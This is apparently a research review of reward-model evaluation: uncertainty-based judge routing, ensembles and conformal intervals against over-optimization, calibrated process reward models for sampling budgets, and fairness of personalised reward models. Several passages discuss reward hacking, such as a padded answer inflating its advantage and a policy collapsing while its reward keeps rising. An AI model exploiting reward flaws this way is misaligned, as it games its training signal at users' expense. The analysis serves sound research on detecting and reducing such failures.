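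The judge takes longer on uncertain pairs, though, so equal numbers of calls do not take equal time. With 24% of the RewardBench pairs sent to the judge, the test took 540 seconds when the team chose the pairs by uncertainty and 361 seconds when it chose them at random. Routing by uncertainty still does better in the same time. It reached 89.2% on RewardBench in 245 seconds, while random routing needed 541 seconds to reach 89.1%. On RM-Bench, its lead at the largest budget shrinks from 4.8 points for equal calls to about 3.4 for equal time, assuming random routing improves steadily between the measured budgets.

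Random routing is a weak baseline. Xu and colleagues did not try the simpler rule of sending the judge the pairs with predictions nearest to 50%, so their results can't show that it helps to separate unfamiliar pairs from divisive ones. They also did not try routing by subject. The judge is far better than the reward model at mathematics and code, and a rule that sent it only those pairs would average 85.5% on RM-Bench. That might take more calls than the largest budget in the table, but it requires no uncertainty estimate. The uncertainty estimate seems not to have helped at all on RewardBench's safety prompts, where accuracy at the largest budget was 90.0% with uncertainty routing and 91.6% with random routing.

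The team also used the combination to train policies. The policy wrote four answers to each of about 19,000 prompts, and the training algorithm rewarded each answer by its average gap to the other three. Arena-Hard then tested the policies on open-ended questions. When about 18% of the pairs went to the judge, the win rate was 29.8% with uncertainty routing and 28.5% with random routing. Without the judge, it was 28.1%. The confidence intervals extend about 2 points each way, so any of these differences could be due to chance.

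Uncertainty routing beat random routing in eight of nine comparisons (three tests at three budgets each), which suggests a small real benefit. But the comparisons overlap and are noisy. For example, sending 6% of the pairs to the judge at random lowered the Arena-Hard win rate from 28.1% to 26.5%, although a better judge should hardly make training worse.

### Ensembles against over-optimization

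The earliest attempts to use uncertainty estimates to make language model training safer relied on ensembles. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) trained five reward models and used a larger "gold" reward model, in place of people, to measure the real quality of answers. Each answer received either the lowest of its five scores or their average minus a penalty for disagreement between the models. Both rules prevented over-optimization in best-of-N selection, even with 12,500 answers per prompt and a quarter of the training labels wrong. In PPO, both rules reduced over-optimization, but preventing it also required a small penalty for drifting from the initial policy.

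*Helping or Herding?* reported less encouraging results. On human preference data, the plain average of five scores usually did about as well as rules that penalized disagreement, so most of the benefit probably came from averaging out errors. After training with an ensemble, about 50% of answers were written as lists, compared with 8% in the preference data, because its members all scored lists highly. Ensembles also tend to underestimate uncertainty on answers far from their training data, and training moves the policy toward such answers. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) takes reward hacking as established and addresses the narrower question of when averaging several evaluators can reduce it.

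### Conformal intervals and coverage

Pan, Yang and colleagues rely on a single reward model and conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to set intervals with a chosen coverage. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value, here the rating the answer received.

For each answer, the reward model first predicts quantiles that divide the range of possible ratings into slices of equal probability. Suppose there are 20 slices of 5% each and the target coverage is 90%. For each held-out answer, the method finds the narrowest single slice, then the narrowest run of two adjacent slices, then of three, and so on, until the run contains the real rating, and it records the number of slices in that run. With 99 held-out answers, it takes the 90th smallest count. If that is 19, the interval for any new answer is its narrowest run of 19 slices. If the quantiles were perfect, 18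 slices would be enough, so the extra slice corrects for slight overconfidence.

The guarantee assumes that a new answer comes from the same source as the held-out ones. Its count is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so the count has at least a 90% chance of being among the first 90. When it is, the answer's interval contains its rating.

Every interval has the same number of slices, but their width varies from answer to answer. Pan, Yang and colleagues treat the width as a sign of how unreliable the reward is. That is questionable, because the quantiles describe how much ratings vary among similar answers, which is largely aleatoric uncertainty. The interval need not widen for an answer unlike any in the training data, and the network may extrapolate its quantiles as wrongly as it would a score.

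In training, the method converts each width into a noise variance. It subtracts the group's average noise variance from the variance of the scores, which leaves the signal variance. GRPO then uses the signal's standard deviation in place of the scores' own, and multiplies each answer's advantage by

signal variance / (signal variance + the answer's noise variance).

In the earlier example, where the padded answer scored 20 and the useful one 8, suppose that the noise has a standard deviation of 10 for the padded answer and 1 for each of the others. The padded answer's advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.40, which is a large improvement. But the useful answer's advantage goes from −0.15 to −0.22, because the method still compares it with the plain average of 9, which the padded answer has inflated. Training would still make the useful answer less likely. (The published formula also divides the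 full width of a 90% interval by 1.645. For a bell curve, the divisor should be twice that, so the formula doubles the noise's standard deviation.)

The experiments use a simpler test, in which each method ranks the test answers by uncertainty and the team measures the squared error of the predicted rewards on the half it ranks as most certain.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
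|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimate, random half | 0.611 | 1.481 | 0.173 |
| Ensemble | 0.433 | 0.473 | 0.110 |
| Best of the other methods | 0.396 | 0.403 | 0.042 |
| Conformal intervals by Pan, Yang and colleagues | 0.387 | 0.383 | 0.013 |

The conformal method has the lowest error on all three datasets, although its lead is clear only on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the ratings measure how harmful an answer is. The methods differ in how they predict rewards, so a low error could come from better predictions or from a better choice of which predictions to trust. Reporting each method's error on all the answers would have separated these two effects.

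The paper doesn't report how often the intervals contained the true rating, although its theorems are about this coverage. The abstract claims less reward hacking and better aligned policies, but the results include no policy training, and the discussion of limitations leaves broader tests of policy training to future work. The intervals may help in training, but there is no evidence yet that they do.

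### Deciding how many answers to sample

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and developers often read its score as the probability that the solution will end in a correct answer. Testers can measure that probability directly by having a language model finish the same partial solution several times and counting the correct answers. Preference data rarely allow a similar measurement because each pair has only a few votes.

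Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, ran eight continuations from each step of each solution. The problems came from MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a harder American competition. They graded the process reward models mainly by the Brier score, using the measured success rate as the outcome. If a model predicts 90% and two of the eight continuations are correct, the squared error is (0.90 − 0.25)², or 0.42. With only eight continuations, even perfect predictions would score up to 0.03.

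The main process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, overestimated the chance of success for all six language models, especially for weaker models and harder problems. Its worst Brier score was 0.414, for R1-Qwen-7B on the AIME problems, where always predicting 50% would have scored no worse than 0.25. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) reports the error from overestimates separately as the "positive Brier score", which made up 0.402 of the 0.414. One reason for the overestimates is that the process reward model's input doesn't identify which language model will finish the solution.

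To correct the predictions, Park and colleagues fine-tuned the process reward model on measured success rates from 500 other problems. The fine-tuned model predicts the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the probability of success. Standard corrections such as temperature scaling worked less well, particularly on the AIME problems, because they adjust any two equal scores by the same amount, even when the scores come from different problems.

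The team then used the predictions to decide how many answers to draw. If each answer has a probability p of being correct, the number needed for a probability C of at least one correct answer is

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up.

For C = 99%, that means drawing 2 answers when p is 90%, 7 when p is 50%, and 44 when p is 10%. If the model overestimates p, the system draws too few answers. For example, if the model predicts 90% and the true value is 10%, the system draws 2 answers and has only a 19% chance that at least one is correct. To be cautious, the team used the 10th percentile for p. It also capped the number of answers at 64.

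| Model writing the solutions | Brier score before calibration | Brier score after | Accuracy with one answer | Best of 64 | Calibrated budget | Share of the 64 answers used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MATH500* | | | | | | |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.241 | 0.069 | 22.6% | 47.6% | 46.2% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.205 | 0.121 | 46.6% | 64.4% | 62.2% | 36% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.161 | 0.089 | 67.3% | 82.4% | 80.4% | 34% |
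| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.148 | 0.083 | 75.6% | 86.4% | 85.7% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.154 | 0.127 | 69.7% | 76.6% | 75.4% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.101 | 0.082 | 79.9% | 85.4% | 83.7% | 23% |
| *AIME* | | | | | | |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.414 | 0.069 | 14.1% | 26.7% | 18.0% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.289 | 0.072 | 8.9% | 11.7% | 18.9% | 91% |

Without calibration, the rule drew little more than one answer per problem and was hardly more accurate than a single answer. With calibration, it kept most of the benefit of 64 answers on MATH500 while using between 23% and 64% of them. The AIME results are too noisy to interpret because they cover only 60 problems. In the last two rows, the rule used close to 64 answers per problem, yet one result is 9 points below best-of-64 and the other is 7 points above.

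A low Brier score can also come from easy predictions. For Llama 3.2 1B on the AIME problems, calibration cut the score from 0.194 to 0.003. The model solves only 0.4% of the problems, so always predicting failure would do about as well.

The rule has a flaw that calibration can't fix, because it allocates the most answers to problems that are nearly hopeless. If each answer has a probability p of being correct, generating a second answer raises the chance of having at least one correct answer by p(1 − p). That is 25 percentage points when p is 50%, about 5 points when p is 95%, and only about 1 point when p is 1%. A limited budget should therefore favour problems of medium difficulty. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) compared the rule with an ideal allocation based on each problem's actual difficulty. The rule achieved 50 to 100% of the ideal allocation's gain over equal budgets where the language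 model mostly succeeds, but almost none of that gain where the model mostly fails.

Newer methods use more of the predicted distribution. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) bases the budget on the whole distribution rather than one percentile. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), the model predicts a success rate μ and a reliability κ for each step. The standard deviation is then √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)), so if μ is 0.8, it is 0.2 when κ is 3 and 0.04 when κ is 99. The method ranks solutions by their average μ minus a multiple of this uncertainty. It stops early if it has a reliable answer and otherwise directs more samples to the uncertain steps.

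### Calibration and gains in use

Of the main studies here, only Park and colleagues' reports both a calibration measure and a gain from using the uncertainty scores. Xu and colleagues show that accuracy falls as uncertainty rises, but they report neither an ECE nor a Brier score. Pan, Yang and colleagues report neither measured coverage nor a trained policy, and *RewardUQ* doesn't test any use of the scores.

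On MATH500, the more calibration lowered a language model's Brier score, the more it raised accuracy over the uncalibrated rule. The table lists the six models in this order, with accuracy gains from 23 points for Llama 3.2 1B to 4 points for Qwen2.5 7B. But the uncalibrated rule drew only about one answer per problem, so these gains mostly reflect the value of drawing more answers. A fixed budget of 15 or 20 answers would also have beaten it. On the AIME problems, the Brier score fell further, by 0.19 to 0.35, but accuracy rose by only 1 to 10 points, and the order of the models' gains was different.

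The link is weaker still for the other two process reward models. With Math-Shepherd, the uncalibrated rule used 9% of the 64 answers and solved 84.4% of the MATH500 problems for Qwen2.5 7B, while the calibrated rule used 10% and solved 83.5%. With ReasonEval, the uncalibrated rule was more accurate for five of the six language models, and it used fewer answers each time. ReasonEval is poor at picking the best solution. Its best-of-64 accuracy for R1-Qwen-7B was 62.8%, below the 75.6% for a single answer, so a larger budget mainly increased the chance of selecting a wrong answer.

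ReasonEval was fairly well calibrated from the start, while the Qwen process reward model was badly calibrated but chose well. As Park and colleagues explain, a badly calibrated model can still choose well because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. Squaring every predicted probability, for example, would ruin the calibration without changing any choices. A developer who always draws the same number of answers therefore has no reason to prefer the model with the better Brier score. A developer who varies the number needs good calibration, a model that can rank the answers, and a sensible rule for deciding how many to draw.

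Tests of use that involve policy training can hide real differences between uncertainty estimates, as the wide intervals on Arena-Hard show. Routing on a benchmark avoids most of that problem because it involves no policy training. One routing test missing from these studies would keep the reward model's predictions, the judge and the number of calls fixed, change only the uncertainty estimates, and check whether the methods that *RewardUQ* ranks highest also gain the most accuracy per call.

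## New users, minority users and what the model knows about them

Tests of tunable reward models usually report average accuracy over all users. Critics object that this average can be high even if the model fails people with unusual tastes or people who were not in its training data. The average also doesn't show whether the model's confidence is justified by the information it has about each user.

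Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, simulate two users who rank four kinds of pet. The users agree on the best and the worst but not on the two in the middle. A Bradley-Terry model with no information about the user scored 94.9% on the full dataset but 63.3% on a version containing only the pairs on which the users disagree.

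### Equal averages, different users

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports results separately for eight simulated users from PersonalLLM, each an existing reward model. User 8 agrees with the majority of the eight only 33% of the time.

The table compares an ordinary reward model with three personalised methods. Group preference optimization (GPO) trains a small network to predict a user's preferences from a few examples. The user-embedding method learns a list of numbers for each user and adds it to the model's input. The averages are calculated from the eight users' results.

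| Reward model | Average | User 8 | Worst-served user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no information about the user | 72% | 35% | 35% |
| GPO | 72% | 81% | 46% |
| A separate model for each user | 81% | 71% | 71% |
| User embedding | 84% | 57% | 57% |

The ordinary model and GPO have the same average accuracy, but GPO is far more accurate for user 8 and less than 50% accurate for two other users. The user-embedding method has the best average, but a developer who cares most about the worst-served user would choose separate models. Dong and colleagues argue that the protection of minority views should be measured separately.

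### Where the 36-point difference comes from

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on three datasets. Two of the methods use no information about the user. They report differences of up to 36% between methods when users strongly disagree. They measured disagreement by counting the pairs on which at least one user differs from the others, and the pairs on which at least 30% of users differ from the majority.

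| | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 6 simulated | 8 simulated | 5 people |
| Pairs with any disagreement | 100% | 87% | 49% |
| Pairs with at least 30% dissent | 98% | 16% | 27% |
| *Accuracy with the most training data* | | | |
| Ordinary model | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| User's ID added to the prompt | 50% | 72% | 61% |
| A separate model for each user | 80% | 86% | 62% |
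| User embedding | 86% | 88% | 68% |

The 36 points match the gap on P-SOUPS between the user-embedding method and the model that saw only an ID. Users in P-SOUPS have opposite tastes in expertise, informativeness and style by design, so a model that ignores the user can do little better than guess. The size of the gap therefore depends on the dataset as much as on the methods. On the Reddit summaries, the only dataset with real people, the user-embedding method beats the ordinary model by just 4 points.

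Dong and colleagues propose estimating beforehand how much personalisation could help. The "room for personalization" is the gap between the accuracy of an unpersonalised model and the rate at which users would repeat their own choices. On the Reddit summaries, always picking the majority's favourite would be right 81 to 87% of the time, depending on the user. If people repeat their choices 90% of the time, perfect personalisation could add only 3 to 9 points. The 90% is a guess based on the reliability of survey questionnaires, because the dataset has no repeated judgements.

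### The safety cost

In the same paper, Dong and colleagues warn that personalisation can cause up to 20% "safety misalignment". They took a reward model that did well on RewardBench, trained it further on users' preferences, and ran RewardBench again. They call any drop in performance a "personalization tax", and the drops were largest on P-SOUPS.

| Reward model | Users' preferences | Safety | Reasoning | Chat |
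|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 51% | 92% | 84% | 96% |
| Ordinary model | 49% | 70% | 58% | 65% |
| User's ID added to the prompt | 50% | 70% | 54% | 74% |
| A separate model for each user | 66% | 82% | 77% | 76% |

Most of the loss in safety accuracy probably comes from further training, rather than from personalisation. The training data has little to do with safety and, in P-SOUPS, is contradictory unless the model has information about the user. Safety accuracy fell by 22 points in the ordinary model, which does not personalise, and by 10 points in the separate models. On all three datasets, the separate models kept more of their safety accuracy than an ordinary model trained on the same preferences. A fairer measure of the tax would compare each personalised model with an ordinary one trained on the same data.

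A loss of 10 points still matters to a developer. RewardBench may also miss the most worrying failure, because none of its prompts includes a user history that favours a harmful answer.

### Measuring fairness across users

*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a reward model serves people with common tastes better than people with rare ones. Each user's support rate is the share of other users who agree with that user's preferences or, in one of the two datasets, the share of users with the same preferred style. The 15% of users with the lowest support rates form the minority.

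Besides accuracy for the minority and the majority, they report three measures of inequality:

- The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of users' accuracies divided by their mean.
- The Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, is the average difference between two users' accuracies divided by twice the mean.
- The slope is how much accuracy rises with the support rate, according to a straight line fitted to all users.

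Suppose nine users share a taste and get 85% accuracy, while the tenth user has a different taste and gets 35%. The average is 80%, the same as if all ten got 80%, but the coefficient of variation is 0.19 and the Gini coefficient is 0.06, when both would be zero if accuracy were equal. Accuracy rises by 50 points as support rises by 80 points, from 10% to 90%, so the slope of accuracy against support is 0.63.

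All three measures would be zero for a model that scored responses at random for everyone, so a developer could improve them by making the model worse for the majority. Zhao and colleagues therefore insist that the measures be read together with accuracy. They aim for a Pareto improvement, which helps at least one group without harming any other. Their method trains a specialist model for each group, then trains a single model to reproduce the differences between the scores each specialist gives to the two responses in its group's pairs. The final model can be used without identifying a user's group.

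The tests use 100 simulated users from PersonalLLM and 500 from DSP, a dataset of answers in different styles. In DSP, 60% of users prefer an academic style, 25% prefer a business style, and 5% prefer each of three other styles.

| Reward model | PersonalLLM: minority | Majority | Slope | DSP: minority | Majority | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.7% | 87.9% | 0.77 | 31.5% | 78.8% | 0.68 |
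| Variational preference learning | 50.3% | 86.7% | 0.74 | 30.9% | 77.2% | 0.66 |
| GPO | 34.0% | 88.8% | 0.80 | 33.7% | 78.2% | 0.64 |
| User embedding | 70.3% | 89.3% | 0.52 | 69.7% | 78.4% | 0.24 |
| User embedding, extra weight on minority data | 73.3% | 90.1% | 0.47 | 72.7% | 76.4% | 0.17 |
| *PAFO* | 75.0% | 91.1% | 0.42 | 74.5% | 78.7% | 0.17 |

Personalisation alone does not guarantee fairness. On PersonalLLM, two personalised methods did worse for minority users than the ordinary model did. GPO scored 34% for minority users on this test, although it scored 81% for user 8 in the tests by Dong and colleagues. The two tests used different base models and different amounts of data per user (only 20 training pairs on PersonalLLM), so a fairness result from one setup may not hold in another.

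*PAFO* has the best results for minorities on both datasets, but its lead is small. The PersonalLLM minority consists of 15 users with 20 test pairs each, so the lead of 1.7 points over extra weighting amounts to five pairs out of 300. Testing each user on only 20 pairs also inflates the measures of inequality. If every user had a true accuracy of 89%, chance alone would produce a coefficient of variation of about 0.08, a large part of *PAFO*'s 0.13.

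Accuracy also doesn't show how confident a model is when it wrongly predicts a minority user's preference. In one example, a user who likes a literary style prefers a rhyming answer about job hunting. The user-embedding model scored that answer 3.77 points below a plain one, which amounts to 98% confidence that the user would prefer the plain answer. *PAFO* scored the rhyming answer 0.66 points above the plain one, which amounts to 66% confidence in the correct preference.

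### Testing on people the model has never met

The users in these fairness tests also appear in the training data. A method that learns an embedding for each known user has none for a new user. In another test on PersonalLLM, Dong and colleagues gave each method 30 preference pairs from a new user. GPO reached 83%, compared with 74% for the ordinary model and 73% for the model of the most similar existing user. A separate model trained on the full data reached 85%. GPO was thus the best method for new users, but for existing users it did worse than both the separate models and the user-embedding method.

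*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method designed for new users. The reward model learns a set of features that all users share, and each user's reward is a weighted sum of them. For a new user, the developer keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights, which takes few examples.

Barreto and colleagues test their method on 500 users who took no part in training. Each user likes or dislikes 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length or its number of adverbs. They plot accuracy on new pairs against the number of choices each user supplies. A developer can learn more from this curve than from a single score, because one method may be best after five choices and another after a hundred. Their method, with 32 features, scored about 70% after 10 choices and worked well after 30, then improved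 only slightly with more.

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two models from 2024, did no better than chance when given the same 10 choices in their prompts. This result may not apply to real users, who rarely choose answers based on adverbs. Refitting only the last layer of an ordinary reward model didn't help either, which is a reason for caution about MRMBench's idea that developers could tune a reward model this way. Ten choices may be too few to find the right weights, even if the model already contains the necessary information.

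Barreto and colleagues also prove a result that applies to the design of test sets. For a fixed model, the main part of the difference between its measured and true average loss is proportional to

√((W/n + B) / m),

where m is the number of users, n is the number of pairs from each, W is the variation within a user's results, and B is the variation between users. More pairs per user shrink only W/n, so with few users the error never disappears.

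Suppose a reward model's true accuracy averages 80% across users, with a standard deviation of 15 points. A test with five random users and 10,000 pairs from each estimates that average with a standard error of 6.7 points. With 500 users and 20 pairs from each, the standard error is 0.8 points, even though the test has a fifth as many pairs in total. But 20 pairs are too few to judge how well the model serves any one user, so a test of fairness needs many users and many pairs from each.

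### Calibrated overall, wrong for everyone

Average calibration can mislead in the same way as average accuracy. Suppose half of the users prefer a formal answer to a casual one with 90% probability, the other half prefer it with 10% probability, and a reward model predicts 50% for everybody. The model is off by 40 percentage points for every user, but its ECE is zero because the formal answer wins half of all comparisons. Its prediction also matches the population's vote share, which is the target of pairwise calibration.

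The relevant kind of calibration here is per user, which means that the predictions for each user match that user's own choices. A tester can measure it by computing a separate ECE from each user's comparisons. In the example, the ECE is 0.40 for every user.

Symmetrizing the test set would hide this error again, because the constant 50% prediction would then have an ECE of zero even for a single user. The tester has to keep the answers in a meaningful order, such as the formal answer first, or use the Brier score. The constant 50% prediction has a Brier score of 0.25, while correct predictions of 90% and 10% score 0.09.

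Real users also supply too little data for separate estimates. In PRISM, they average only 5.7 conversations each. If someone prefers the formal answer 70% of the time and judges 10 pairs, a correct prediction of 70% will still differ from the observed share by about 11 percentage points on average. A practical test would therefore pool users who have something in common, such as a rare taste or the same number of recorded choices.

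### Whether confidence follows information about the user

The 50% prediction is a mistake only if the model has evidence about the user's taste and does not use it. If the model knows that the two groups exist and are equally large, Bayes' rule gives the correct predictions.

| The user's earlier choices | Chance that the user is in the formal group | Correct prediction for the formal answer |
|---|---|---|
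| None | 50% | 50% |
| Formal | 90% | 82% |
| Formal, formal | 98.8% | 89% |
| Formal, casual | 50% | 50% |

A tester can therefore test both properties at once by revealing a user's choices one at a time and checking the predictions' calibration and Brier score after each choice. A model that jumps to 99% after one formal choice is overconfident by 17 points. If the model stays at 50%, it remains calibrated over the whole population, but its Brier score doesn't improve.

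Accuracy alone does not show all of the improvement from seeing a user's earlier choices. The best possible accuracy rises from 50% with no earlier choices to 82% with one, and stays at 82% with two. The Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.148 with one choice, and again to 0.125 with two, because the model can then separate users whose taste is clear from users whose choices conflict.

### Judges that state their certainty

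Dong, Hu and Collier ran a similar test in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024), using facts about users instead of their past choices. A language model read a description of a real person, predicted which of two answers that person had chosen, and rated its certainty from 1 to 100. They counted certainty of 80 or more as high.

On PRISM, GPT-4 was right about 90% of the time when its certainty was high and 70% otherwise. On OpinionQA, which consists of American survey questions, the figures were 80% and 60%. But GPT-4's certainty was high in only 12% of cases on PRISM and 16% on OpinionQA. GPT-3.5's stated certainty did not predict its accuracy on OpinionQA, where the model was right 57% of the time with high certainty and 58% without. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

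The team then removed facts from the descriptions. The table shows GPT-4's results with all the known facts about the person, with only three (education, location and ethnicity), and with religion alone.

| Facts about the person | OpinionQA: high certainty | Accuracy, all cases | PRISM: high certainty | Accuracy, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 480 cases | 63% | 120 cases | 73% |
| Three | 239 cases | 61% | 115 cases | 71% |
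| Religion | 10 cases | 59% | 92 cases | 73% |

On OpinionQA, GPT-4's certainty fell sharply as facts about the user were removed, as it should when the answer depends on the person. On PRISM it fell much less, but GPT-4 was as accurate with religion alone as with the full description, so there was little reason for its certainty to fall. Dong, Hu and Collier explain that one PRISM answer is often clearly better whoever the user is. A test should therefore compare the change in confidence with the change in accuracy, instead of requiring confidence to fall.

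People found the task hard too. On 300 OpinionQA cases, the majority vote of three annotators who read the same descriptions was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4. The descriptions may contain too little information for anyone to do much better.

### Choosing what to ask

If a model represents its uncertainty about a user, that uncertainty can also be used to choose the next question to ask them. Variational preference learning, by Poddar and colleagues, turns a few of a user's choices into a probability distribution over z, a list of numbers that describes the user's taste. The reward model then scores responses with z as an extra input. For a new user, the method selects the questions whose answers are expected to reveal the most about z.

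In the example with two groups, a choice between a formal and a casual answer has 1 bit of entropy before the user replies. If the model knew the user's group, 0.47 bits would remain, so the reply gives 0.53 bits of information about the group. A choice between red and green as a colour of the rainbow also has 1 bit of entropy, but the reply reveals nothing about the user, because the whole bit would remain even if the model knew the group.

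Poddar and colleagues found that choosing questions this way halved the number needed for the same performance in simulated control tasks, such as a robot learning where a user wants it to go. They only suggest that the method could work for language models. *T-POP* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models, favouring answers that would reduce uncertainty about the user's preferences. This works better than favouring answers that are hard for the language model itself to predict.

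Asking users good questions helps only if the model uses their answers. With two simulated users, one who values helpfulness and one who values honesty, variational preference learning scored 74.8%, compared with 49.8% for an ordinary model. With four users, it scored 61.5% and the ordinary model 53.5%. But in Dong and colleagues' results for eight users, its accuracy is identical to the ordinary model's for every user. Unless this is a copying error, the method had learned to predict choices without using information about the user. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* that this failure, known as posterior collapse, can occur when users supply few choices.

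### Uncertainty about a user and uncertainty about a shared reward

Lee and colleagues also represent each user as a distribution, but compare it with a set of preference styles that all users share. The closer a style is to the user's distribution, the more weight it gets. If the styles disagree about two answers, the predicted probability moves towards 50%:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(μ / √(1 + πσ²/8)),

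where μ is the weighted average of the gaps that the styles give and σ² is their weighted variance. Suppose that one style puts A ahead by 4 points and another puts it behind by 2. For a user with equal weight on both, μ is 1 and σ² is 9, so the prediction is 62%, compared with 73% if the model ignored the variance. For a user with all the weight on the first style, it is 98%.

This is close to what the example of formal and casual answers requires. It also comes closest to a joint test, because Lee and colleagues report accuracy for existing and new users along with cross-entropy, the Brier score and ECE. But they calculate ECE over all users together, so it could not detect a model that predicts 50% for everyone in that example.

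Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, address a different kind of uncertainty. They assume that everyone shares one reward, and that people differ in how reliably they choose the better answer:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(s × (r(A) − r(B))),

where s depends on facts such as the rater's age and education. If A leads by 1 point, a rater with s = 2 chooses it 88% of the time and a rater with s = 0.5 chooses it 62% of the time. A rater with a negative s tends to choose the worse answer. To fit users who prefer formal and casual answers, this model would have to treat one group as systematically wrong, although the two groups merely have different tastes.

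The method gives a confidence interval for the shared reward. In simulations, its 95% intervals contained the true reward 92 to 95% of the time. Liu, Lu and Sun also used the intervals for best-of-N selection with a reward model trained on PRISM, choosing the answer with the highest lower bound instead of the highest score. A separate reward model, standing in for human judges, rated these answers slightly higher at all five values of N. The intervals describe uncertainty only about the shared reward, so an interval can be narrow and correct even when the prediction for a particular user is badly wrong.

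No published benchmark appears to score both tunability and calibration for each user. Personalized RewardBench could not easily do this because it has only one question per user. PersonalRewardBench is a better starting point because it contains real histories. A tester could show the reward model none, then one, three and five of a person's past choices, record the Brier score at each step, and report it separately for people whose choices usually differ from the majority's.

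## Does a high test score predict what the tuned system will write?

The tests described so far grade a reward model's own judgements, but users see only what the policy writes, so a developer needs to know whether reward models with higher scores lead to better answers. In the RewardBench 2 experiments, higher-scoring models led to better answers in best-of-N selection, but hardly at all after PPO. The question is harder for tunable reward models because the answers have to improve for each user separately. Two recent studies of these models reach opposite conclusions.

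### Equal accuracy, different policies

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024), an early test of the general question, trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model then took a turn as the true standard of quality, with the other nine treated as imperfect copies of it, which gave 90 pairings.

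For each pairing, the team compared the copy's accuracy with the share of the possible improvement achieved by training on the copy. Suppose a policy's true quality rises from 2 to 6 when it trains on the standard, and from 2 to 5 when it trains on the copy. Training on the copy then achieved 75% of the possible improvement.

Spearman's rank correlation between accuracy and improvement was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, so accuracy helped predict the result. But reward models of similar accuracy could still produce policies of quite different quality. The ten models differed in how much of their training data was wrong, so the link is probably weaker for a developer choosing among several good reward models.

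If a reward model's score were the true quality plus independent noise, both following bell curves, its accuracy would predict how much of a gain in score is real. If the noise varied as much as the quality, the model would rank 75% of pairs correctly, and half of any gain would be real. At 90% accuracy, about 90% of the gain would be real. Wen and colleagues found cases that did not fit this curve. When they trained reward models to copy one standard, true quality hardly fell however hard they selected for the copy's score. With another standard, true quality fell for nearly every copy, including some of similar accuracy. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs doesn't show whether the errors fall on the answers that optimization selects.

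Wen and colleagues also tried comparing five answers per prompt instead of two, which raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. They also tested expected calibration error (ECE), which had correlations of only 0.17 and 0.06. These results are a reason to be wary of picking a reward model by its ECE, although the design may have made ECE look worse than it is. Flipped labels were the only planned difference between the ten models, and Shen and colleagues found that flipped labels can lower ECE while making a model less accurate.

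More recently, *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose scores differed by no more than 0.6 points on any of three benchmarks. The team then used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed, even though its reward kept rising.

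Lai and colleagues think the result comes from the reasons the two models gave for their verdicts. A reward model might correctly prefer a comforting answer to a cold one but cite its bullet points as the reason, and a policy trained on such verdicts may learn to write bullet points. On one benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro rated the reasons unsound for 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40% of Qwen3-14B's. The explanation is plausible, but the two models differ in many other ways.

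### Accurate scores that barely vary

A reward model can also be perfectly accurate and still train a policy very slowly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin and colleagues trace this to low reward variance, meaning that the scores differ little among the answers the policy writes.

Suppose a policy writes a good answer half the time, a fair answer the other half, and gibberish almost never. Here are two invented reward models that both use the full range from −1 to 1.

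| | Share of the policy's answers | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 50% | 1.00 | 1 |
| Fair answer | 50% | 0.98 | −1 |
| Gibberish | almost 0% | −1 | 0 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Reward variance | | 0.0001 | 1 |

Training makes an answer more likely in proportion to how far its score lies above the policy's average. The good answer is 0.01 above the average under model P and 1 above it under model Q, so model Q trains the policy about 100 times as fast. Its one mistake, ranking gibberish above a fair answer, does no harm because the policy hardly ever writes gibberish. (GRPO's rescaling of the scores would remove most of the difference in so simple a case, but Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions apply to GRPO too.)

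Their theorem gives a minimum time for the policy to improve by a given amount. This minimum is proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to a thousandth makes the minimum time ten times as long. This holds for any measure of quality, no matter how accurate the reward model is.

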